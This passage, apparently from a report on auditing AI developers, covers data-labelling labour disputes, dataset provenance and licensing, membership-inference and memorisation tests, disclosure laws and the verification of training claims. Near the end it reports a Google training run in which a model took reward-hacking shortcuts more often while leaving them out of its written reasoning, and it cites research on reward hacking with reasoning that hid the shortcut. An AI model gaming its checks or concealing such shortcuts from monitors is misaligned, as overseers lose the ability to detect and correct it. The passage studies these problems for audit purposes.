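Before assigning responsibility, an auditor needs a list of the suppliers, and companies don't always provide one. Silva (2026) reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which labelling services they used for their models. Working from public sources for the research group SOMO, Silva found at least 30 suppliers used by Microsoft, Nvidia and those three companies, though the real number is probably higher. Eighteen of the suppliers found apparently worked for Amazon.

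Working conditions at these suppliers are the subject of several recent disputes:

- In 2025, reporters found workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI and said they earned less than the legal minimum wage. Scale AI told SOMO that its safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimums.
- In September 2025, media reports said that GlobalLogic, a contractor, had fired workers who were improving Google's Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions.
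- In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, who do AI training and other work for Meta, went on strike for union recognition and better pay.
- In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in four European countries, alleging invasive tracking and compulsory biometric checks of workers on Outlier. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts the number of freelancers on the platform at more than 900,000, and names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among Scale AI's customers.

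The last dispute is partly about consent. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports the allegation that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). But if workers can't earn anything without agreeing, their agreement is weak evidence that they consented freely. An auditor of a Scale AI customer would also want to know whether the customer had ever asked about this.

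When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied responsibility as employers and pointed to their vendors. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* recounts that more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Nairobi have sued both Meta and its contractor Samasource Kenya over severe psychological harm. Courts in different countries may disagree about whether the developer is legally responsible, but an auditor can investigate the more factual question of how much control the developer had over the workers' terms.

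US workers who trained the model now called Gemini through Google's supplier Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaining and organising. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, which had provided roughly 30% of Appen's revenue, and said it would move the work to new suppliers. Google gave efficiency as its reason, and the timing doesn't prove that the pay rise played a part. But a customer that provides 30% of a supplier's revenue has a lot of influence over what that supplier can pay its workers.

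Developers' existing checks on their vendors also show what they can find out when they want to. Silva found that Amazon screens the labelling vendors on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no sign that it screens them for labour conditions. A company that can check these things will find it hard to argue that it could not ask about wages.

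### Contracts, inspections and workers' own inquiries

It is easiest to start with the paperwork. An auditor can compare the developer's guideline with the version the raters saw, and the price per task with the time the task actually takes. The auditor should also check whether the contract lets the developer inspect its subcontractors' payrolls. If it doesn't, the auditor probably can't verify a promise about raters' wages, and should report that.

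The job titles in Kenya show that contracts have limits as evidence. The contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues examined also offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly salary for reaching targets but didn't specify the targets, so an auditor could read every clause without learning what a worker could expect to earn.

Inspecting suppliers shows more about actual working conditions. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama, a labelling company with many workers in East Africa, at first met none of Fairwork's thresholds. It then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but fell to 3 in the next assessment. An auditor who relied on the 2023 score would soon have had too favourable a picture. These inspections also depend on the supplier's cooperation, and Fairwork had assessed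 only four of the 30 suppliers on Silva's list. Scale AI, one of the companies it scored, calls Fairwork's evaluation too subjective.

Workers can sometimes obtain evidence that inspectors can't. Tighanimine and colleagues helped five content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria who had worked for Teleperformance or Sama to use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The law entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and it can apply outside Europe if the organisation has a base in Europe or moves the data through it. Each worker listed the data they knew the company had collected, requested it, and followed up when something was missing. The process ran from November 2024 to March 2025.

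Four of the five workers received a contract or appointment letter, and Teleperformance sent the fifth no contract. It offered its three former workers a link to their payslips, but two no longer had working logins and the third couldn't download anything. The first copy Sama sent of one worker's non-disclosure agreement was missing the page with clauses 4 to 11, and Sama sent the full version only after a second request.

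The five workers had already spoken publicly about their jobs and had legal help that most data workers lack. They are not a representative sample, and the paper doesn't present them as one. But the companies would find it hard to dismiss the documents, because they supplied them. Auditors could borrow the technique of requesting the same file for several workers and looking for what is missing from some of the copies.

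### Interviews, and people who can't speak freely

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In September 2026 he told Krywko, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

This seems exaggerated, because an auditor can search a million documents, and a payroll is a better guide to wages than a manager's memory. But Chiodo is right that outsiders often don't know which documents matter. An engineer might mention, for example, that the team dropped the official rating guideline in March and has worked from a chat message ever since, which an auditor couldn't learn by reading the guideline.

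Chiodo also wants the audit team to have the same roles as the development team, because he thinks a team can't audit a role it lacks. For the rating task above, the team would need engineers, someone who has written guidelines, someone who has bought labelling services and someone who has worked as a rater. Covering every role at every supplier would take a very large team, and Krywko reports that qualified people are already hard to find. A smaller team could still include, for each major role, someone who can recognise an implausible answer about it. A former rater, for example, might know that four minutes is too short to compare two long medical answers.

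A developer may choose whom an auditor interviews, and may coach them. Secrecy agreements are another obstacle to interviews. The agreements that Sama's workers signed covered information about employees and the company's operations, lasted for five years after the job ended, and allowed Sama to seek court orders against workers who broke them.

Auditors can reduce most of these problems. They can choose interviewees from the payroll and from vendors' account lists, include people who have left, and keep managers out of the room. They can also ask about particular events. It is easier to coach someone to say they follow the guideline than to prepare them to open their last task and explain what they earned for it. If several people describe the same event separately, the auditor can compare their accounts with each other and with the logs. The developer and its vendors can also release interviewees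 from their secrecy agreements for the audit. If they refuse, the auditor should say so in the report.

Fear of retaliation is harder to deal with, because a subcontractor with eight raters can probably guess which of them complained, and a platform can stop offering someone work. Like other partial evidence, interviews can establish a breach more easily than compliance, since thirty contented interviewees may just have been lucky or careful. Auditors who spend months among the staff may also grow reluctant to criticise them.

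Whistleblower laws protect some of these people. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

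But the law covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers and all of a vendor's raters. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to an auditor the company has hired. Underpaying raters doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under the law. California separately protects employees who report other violations of the law to the authorities, but a subcontractor's worker in Nairobi would struggle to use either protection.

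Before the audit starts, an auditor can ask the developer to promise not to retaliate against anyone who talks to the auditor, and to require the same promise from its vendors. The promise is awkward to enforce against a vendor, because the developer's main threat is to end the contract, and the people who spoke up could then lose their jobs.

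## Where the data came from

Unlike raters and engineers, most of the people whose writing, pictures and music go into a model have no dealings with the developer, and many never learn that it used their work. To conclude that the developer used the work properly, an auditor has to establish where it came from. The files rarely record this, so the auditor has to look for evidence elsewhere.

### Six ways of collecting data

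| Way of collecting | Norms mainly at stake | Traces | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawling | Copyright, privacy, the website's terms | Crawler logs, the website's rules on that day | Whoever ran the crawler, website owners, web archives |
| Licensed archives | Contract, copyright | Licences, invoices, delivery records | Both parties to the licence |
| Pirated copies | Copyright | Download records, stored files, staff messages | Mostly the developer |
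| User conversations | Privacy, consent, the developer's own terms | Conversation logs, settings, old privacy policies | The developer |
| Commissioned human data | Consent, contract, employment law | Task files, payments, consent forms | Vendors and subcontractors, sometimes the developer |
| Text from other models | The terms of the company that runs the other model | Prompts and answers, account and payment records | Both companies |

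Crawlers are programs that copy web pages automatically. Many developers don't need their own, because the nonprofit Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008 and lets anyone download the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Common Crawl doesn't filter pages for copyright status or personal information. A developer that uses the archive can therefore show exactly where it got its data while knowing almost nothing about the terms on which people published it.

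Licensed archives usually come with good records, though the contracts tend to be confidential. Outsiders can sometimes guess that a deal exists. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes news sites that blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one because of licensing agreements. An auditor who sees the contract should still ask whether the publisher had the right to license the work for AI training, since a newspaper may own its staff's articles but not a freelancer's photographs.

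The developer holds nearly all the evidence of whether it trained on users' conversations. An auditor could check by sampling users who refused to share their data and searching the training files for their conversations. Developers keep logs of conversations. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations in a copyright case.

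Commissioned data may not be what the developer paid for. A freelancer hired to write original answers can instead copy text from a website or a chatbot, as some crowdworkers already do. The developer then has a contract, a consent form and an invoice for text the freelancer had no right to sell.

### How provenance gets lost

Suppose a biologist publishes a guide to beetles on her website, free for non-commercial use. Someone reposts it elsewhere without the licence notice, and a crawler copies both pages. Software that removes duplicates keeps only the repost, and a filter for personal data deletes the biologist's name. A research group turns the text into questions and answers and uploads them under a licence that allows any use. Another group merges this dataset with hundreds of others. A developer trains a model on the collection, then trains a smaller model on the first model's answers.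 The smaller model may answer questions about beetles well, and its developer can honestly deny ever using the biologist's website.

Each person in this chain passed on a little less information than they received. None of them had to lie to do so, and removing duplicates and personal data is good practice.

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, measured how much licence information goes missing. They traced 1,858 datasets, from 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, back towards their creators. Annotators gathered whatever licence information they could find on the sharing sites GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code and in the original papers. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data, not just to the accompanying code. If they found several, they classified the dataset by the strictest.

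The three sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the annotators searched for the missing licences, the share without one fell to about 30%. On Hugging Face, 1,289 datasets had no listed licence, and the annotators found one elsewhere for most of them (894).

Wrong licences are probably more dangerous than missing ones, because a careful developer will notice when a licence is missing. The annotators classed 432 datasets as non-commercial or academic-only, and Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think this often happens because people assume the code's licence applies to the data. They also found that people frequently replace the original conditions with stricter or looser ones when they repackage datasets.

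The audit recorded the licences that the datasets' creators had declared, but this doesn't establish that they had the right to grant them. Someone who downloads a million forum posts and releases them under a permissive licence may not own any of them. The figures are from 2023, and the sharing sites may have improved since then.

Incomplete documentation of training data is still common in some fields. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) tabulates music systems by their training data, and for 43 of 105 entries the only description is that the data was undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. The tutorial says this does not show that anyone broke the law. But an outside auditor couldn't use these descriptions to confirm that developers complied with it.

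Recording provenance at the start takes much less work than reconstructing it later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends logging each component's source, collection method, licence and restrictions, how the developer filtered it, which version entered training, and who approved any exceptions. The exceptions may be the most useful part for an auditor, because they show where somebody in the company noticed a problem and decided to go ahead.

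### Websites that withdrew consent

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The file can address all crawlers or name particular ones, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. It is a request and has no legal force of its own. The site's terms of service may have legal force, but most crawlers ignore them.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) studied how these signals had changed on about 14,000 web domains that supplied three widely used training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 of the domains were those that contributed the most text, and 10,000 were a random sample. Using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, the researchers collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted text as restricted by robots.txt if its site completely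 barred at least one of a group of AI developers and web archives.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three datasets came from sites with such a bar. By April 2024, that share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest contributors, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service were stricter, and placed some restriction on crawling or AI use for 45% of C4. The two signals often contradicted each other. Sites also treated companies differently. Among C4's largest sources, those that barred OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text, while those that barred Meta supplied 4.1%.

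Website owners have kept adding restrictions since then. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, which follows robots.txt files into 2025, reports that 13.4% of the 100,000 most popular websites blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top 1,000. These figures are shares of websites, not of text, so they can't simply be added to Longpre and colleagues' series.

The timing makes these results hard to use in an audit. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, when almost no sites barred AI crawlers. A site that objected in 2024 hadn't objected when Common Crawl copied it, though Longpre and colleagues don't treat the earlier silence as consent. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found a similar problem in CommonPool, a dataset of images and captions derived from Common Crawl. Some 353,000 of the robots.txt files examined contained instructions for Common Crawl's crawler,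 even though the crawler obeys such files. According to the paper, the owners probably withdrew permission after Common Crawl had archived their pages.

An auditor can at least use the crawler's logs and the Wayback Machine to reconstruct a site's robots.txt rules on the day of the crawl. Whether a developer should keep using pages whose owners have since changed their minds depends on the standard the audit applies. If the developer promised to "respect robots.txt", the auditor needs to know whether that means the rules at the time of collection or at each new training run.

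### Testing a model for a particular text

When a developer won't disclose its training data, an outsider can try to infer it from the model. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text or file was in that data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that the test could work on commercial classification services even when the tester could only send inputs and read the outputs. On language models, testers usually need the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word).

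1. The tester runs the text through the model and computes a score. A simple one is the average log-probability of the tokens:

   s(x) = (1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the text, n is its number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A higher score means the text was more predictable.

2. Some texts are predictable to any model, such as a standard legal notice. The tester therefore subtracts the score from a reference model that didn't train on the text.

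3. The tester chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores above it.

4. To learn how far to trust a flag, the tester estimates two error rates. The true positive rate is the share of texts used in training that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags by mistake.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 books, of which the developer used 100. The test correctly flags 20 of the used books (20%) and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 (5%). Of the 65 books flagged, the developer used only 20, or 31%. The test misses the other 80 books that the developer used.

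In general, if π is the share of texts that the developer used, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If the developer had used only 10 of the 1,000 books, the same test would flag about 52, and 2 of those flags would be right. To judge how likely a flag is to be right, an auditor therefore needs to know roughly what share of the texts the developer used, which is part of what the auditor is trying to find out.

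Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured these rates in unusually good conditions. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's data and training recipe. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one document from each pair, and repeated a late stage of the model's training with the chosen documents in place of some of the original data. The institute's original model served as the reference because, apart from those replacements, it had trained on the same data in the same order.

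They concentrated on 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and inserted one document from each pair once. In 85.4% of the pairs, the inserted document's score rose more than its partner's. The average difference was 0.0221, equivalent to raising the probability of each token by about 2%. The effect is real, but scores varied by more than this between documents. With a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the test correctly flagged 3.8% of the used ones. On the 1,000 books above, a test with those rates would produce about 4 correct flags and 9 wrong ones.

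Some texts are easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the same test detected 52% of short posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. But the test used a closely matched reference model that no outsider would have. Without a reference model, none of the standard tests detected more than 1.6% of the documents at the same false positive rate.

### Why the false positive rate is so hard to establish

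Banaei and colleagues knew which documents were in the training data because they had put them there. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish the test's false positive rate for a commercial model. That rate is the probability that the test would flag a text if the developer had trained the same model without it. To estimate the rate, someone would have to train comparable models without the text and see how often the test still flagged it. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and couldn't afford the training runs anyway.

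Testers have tried to get around this by measuring how often the test flags texts that can't have been in the data, such as news articles from after the model's cutoff date. But newer articles mention different people and events, so they may be less predictable to a model for that reason alone. Das and colleagues, whose work both papers cite, showed that on several published benchmarks, simple classifiers that didn't use the model at all could tell the "used" texts from the "unused" ones better than the membership tests did.

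Another idea is to compare a published text with drafts that its author kept private. Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue against this. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and could as easily have published a book about Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its data. The Harry Potter version will still be more predictable to its model, because the web has many reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter but none about Leo Osborne. The test would therefore wrongly accuse the developer of training on the books.

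Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an outside auditor using a membership inference test as evidence in court. The developer's lawyers run the test on texts that are similar to the disputed one but known to be absent from the training data. It flags many of those too, and the auditor loses credibility.

In a research setting, people can train the missing comparison models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They used a common measure of accuracy, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen used text higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the test never reached 0.7. It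 did better when a model had gone through its data several times, reaching about 0.8 after ten passes. For many texts, the result was close to arbitrary and could change if the model had seen the same data in a different order.

Zhang and colleagues' argument seems right for a single ordinary text and an outsider with no access to the developer's records. An auditor with enough access to fix the problem would hardly need the test, because they could search the training data for a disputed book directly. Banaei and colleagues did a similar search before their experiment, checking all of OLMo's published training data, about 8.3 tebibytes, for passages of 40 words or more that it shared with their documents. The auditor would still need to know whether the developer had handed over everything it trained on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explores cryptographic proofs for this kind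 of question.

### Planted markers, whole collections and memorised passages

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence that avoid their objection, including a planted marker, or canary. A publisher generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random and hides it in the code of a web page. Later, the publisher has the model score all 1,000. If the developer didn't train on the page, the published string is no more likely than any other to score well, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. In general, if the publisher chose from N strings and accepts any rank up to k as proof, the false positive rate is at most k/N. Because the publisher chose the string at random, nobody has to train a comparison model.

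The publisher must plant the marker before the developer collects the page, so this can't help the owners of older works. Filters may delete markers that look like gibberish, and a single copy may leave too faint a trace. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test caught 6% of scientific papers inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each higher level of repetition. A publisher could repeat the marker on many pages, but that makes it easier for the developer's software to spot and remove. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports promising results for better-disguised markers, but they come from simulations rather than from training real models.

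Markers could help an auditor check a promise about future training. If a developer says that it never trains on conversations from users who opt out, the auditor could open ordinary accounts, opt out, put markers in the conversations and test the next model for them. Strong evidence of the markers would establish a breach. If the evidence were weak, the developer might have kept its promise, or a filter might have removed the markers.

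Testing a whole collection is also easier than testing one document, because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that a developer had used a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number rose to 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the same model, which an outsider might really have. A news agency with thousands of articles could supply that many pairs if it also had similar articles that the developer had certainly not used.

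The comparison texts have to be very similar to the texts being tested. Training on some scientific papers also made other scientific papers more predictable, and this effect was larger than that of training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers they had never inserted with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection wouldn't have helped, because the error was in the comparison. *idSCD* (2026) proposes a different test for whole datasets that examines the model's internals, and advises treating the results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

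The most persuasive evidence that a model was trained on a text is that it can reproduce it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They slid a 100-token window along each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens in the window, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a high threshold for an exact 50-token match, since even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

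Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book when given just the opening words of the first chapter. Neither luck nor training on fan pages could plausibly explain that.

Short extracts are less reliable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never trained on. Roughly 24% of the apparent extractions could therefore have been ordinary prediction. The paper recommends running the same procedure on matched texts that weren't used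 in training and using the result to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues would point out that this depends on finding a good match, but a small mismatch matters less when someone has extracted a whole chapter.

An auditor who can't extract a book from a model has little evidence that the developer didn't train on it, and would often be wrong to clear the developer on that basis. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 were in it, but the researchers couldn't extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

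Even extracting a text word for word from a model doesn't show where the developer got its copy, which may have come from a shop, a licensed archive, a pirate site or a fan's blog.

### What developers disclose when they have to

The lawsuit that a group of authors brought against Anthropic depended on whether the company had acquired its books lawfully. In his order of June 2025, Judge William Alsup wrote that the company had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, then at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. He did not extend that ruling to keeping a library of pirated copies.

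The authors learned how Anthropic had obtained its books from the company's records and its staff, which the court could compel Anthropic to produce.

The parties settled the piracy claim before trial for 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly 480,000 eligible works, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Anthropic must also destroy the pirated datasets and certify that it trained no deployed model on them. Outsiders can't check that certification by testing the models.

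Lawsuits are slow and resolve only the questions that the parties need resolved. The authors got their settlement about five years after the first downloads. In the United Kingdom, the photo agency Getty Images largely lost its main claim about the training of an image model because nobody could show that the training had happened there.

Disclosure laws cover more companies but require much less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers must name the main public datasets, say whether they used licensed material, user data or text from other models, and list the web domains that supplied the most text. Large companies have to list the top 10% of domains. If a company crawled a million domains, the owners of 900,000 would not find theirs on the list. Developers of models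 released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must state the data's sources or owners, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

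Under either law, the authors might not have learned what they did from their lawsuit. A company could describe a pirate library as a publicly available dataset, which is true in a sense, and neither law requires an outside audit of the summary. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) criticises the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no access to the data itself.

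The summaries are still useful because they give auditors specific claims to check. If a company states that it bought its books, for example, an auditor with access can ask for the receipts. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that training data alone won't reveal how a model behaves, but they favour requiring developers to disclose and justify how they acquired the data.

### Accusations of distillation

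Data is especially hard to trace when it came from another company's model. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

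The officials are right that distillation is common, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. A company that opened accounts, accepted those terms and trained a rival on the answers probably broke a contract. A company that instead downloaded the same answers from a public dataset may never have accepted the terms. Mahari and colleagues note that people dispute whether OpenAI's terms bind such third parties. OpenAI's terms accounted for 12.3% of the licences in their audit, so this situation is not rare.

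An auditor would therefore have to find out who collected the answers as well as whether the developer trained on them. Tests of the finished model can't show who collected them. Similar phrasing is weak evidence even of distillation, because the web now contains a lot of text from American chatbots and an ordinary crawler will collect some of it. A watermark, a statistical pattern that the American company adds to its model's word choices, would be stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that testers can detect a watermark in a model even when only 5% of its training text carried it. But answers that other people had posted online would carry the watermark too.

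The American companies have records of which accounts sent millions of systematic questions, though the customers may have used false names or resellers. The Chinese companies have the training files and the invoices. If the same questions and answers appeared in both sets of records, an auditor could show that the developer had used them and perhaps trace who collected them. But these companies compete, and their governments are in dispute over the matter, so no auditor is likely to see both sets.

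## What was done in training

An auditor can know exactly what data a developer holds without knowing how the developer used it. Developers make many promises about training. A company may say that it kept instructions for making nerve agents out of the training data, or that it never rewarded its model for flattering users. People who test the finished model usually can't tell whether such a claim is true.

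### Why one model can have many histories

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and gets no useful answer. The developer may have removed every relevant document before training, or trained on those documents and then either taught the model to refuse or suppressed the knowledge in a later round of training. Any of these would explain the result. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several accounts that can't all be true.

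A tester who can train the model further can learn a little more. If a few examples restore the missing ability, the model probably acquired it earlier, and the developer's claim to have excluded the documents looks doubtful. But the model could also have learned most of the chemistry from ordinary textbooks.

Even the exact weights could have come from more than one training history. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the adjustments computed from a batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses this to argue that different datasets can produce the same model. It concludes that even a complete record of the training steps can't formally prove that the developer never used a particular document, but auditors rarely need a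 formal proof.

Repeating the training is not a perfect check either, because large runs don't repeat exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. A machine that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, and 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the differences grow over many steps. So an auditor who repeats a run may get slightly different weights even if the developer was honest.

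Some choices, such as abandoning other training runs, don't affect the weights of the released model. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, and each has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the company releases that one, its test result is much weaker evidence of safety than if it had been the only attempt, even though the weights would be the same in both cases.

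In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) favour querying the model as the minimum for an audit, partly because the results are certain to come from the system being tested. They accept that such audits can't show what a developer intended or whether it adopted best practices.

### The claims an auditor may need to check

Developers often describe their training in general terms. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "vetted" data, "novel reinforcement learning techniques", and filtering for safety and quality. An auditor couldn't check much of this until Google explained what it had removed and how. The table below lists more specific claims a developer might make.

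| Claim | What tests of the finished model can show | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations | A rough guess from the model's size and ability | Chip logs, cloud invoices, electricity use |
| Conversations from users who opted out were excluded | A breach, if the model repeats one of them | Lists of training files, the filter's code and output |
| Training never rewarded flattery | Whether the model flatters, but not why | Reward code, instructions to raters, samples of scored answers |
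| The model didn't train on the safety tests it later passed | Suspiciously good scores on the tests' exact wording | A search of the training files for the questions |
| The developer finished its tests before release | Nothing about dates | Dated test logs that identify the version tested |

The amount of computing power is one of the easier claims to check, because an auditor can estimate it in two ways. For models that use every parameter on every token, a common approximation is

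C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. A developer that reports 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens is claiming about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Suppose the developer's invoices show that it rented 10,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 40% of that on average, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The reported run accounts for only about 30% of this. The rest may have gone on failed runs and experiments, or on a stage of training that the developer didn't mention. The auditor can't tell which from the calculation, but can ask the developer what the remaining computation was used for.

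### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of a training error that would be very hard to diagnose from outside. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning partly to find out whether a model took a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the checks without solving the problem. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the written reasoning too, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

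Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details of the training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, the features of answers that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a good guide to how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

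Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, so the penalty couldn't act on it directly. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

An outsider who could test only the finished model could give it problems that could be solved with a shortcut and count how often it took one. If they could read the model's reasoning, which many commercial services replace with a summary, they might also find that it left out about a third of the shortcuts the model took. They couldn't tell that a penalty had raised this share from 11.2%.

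The same symptom can have other causes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning was about solving the problem honestly. This happened when the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its earlier behaviour. An outsider who blamed every silent shortcut on a penalty like Google's would sometimes accuse a developer of the wrong mistake.

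Training records could have settled most of this. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the start of the run would have shown that the model used to mention more of its shortcuts. The reward code would have shown what the penalty applied to, and the comparison run would have helped isolate the penalty's effect. The auditor would have needed the code that ran, because a plan written beforehand would presumably have described the penalty as Google intended it.

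Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy is valuable, but it is a promise about training, so outsiders can't confirm it by talking to Gemini.

### Searching for a hidden objective

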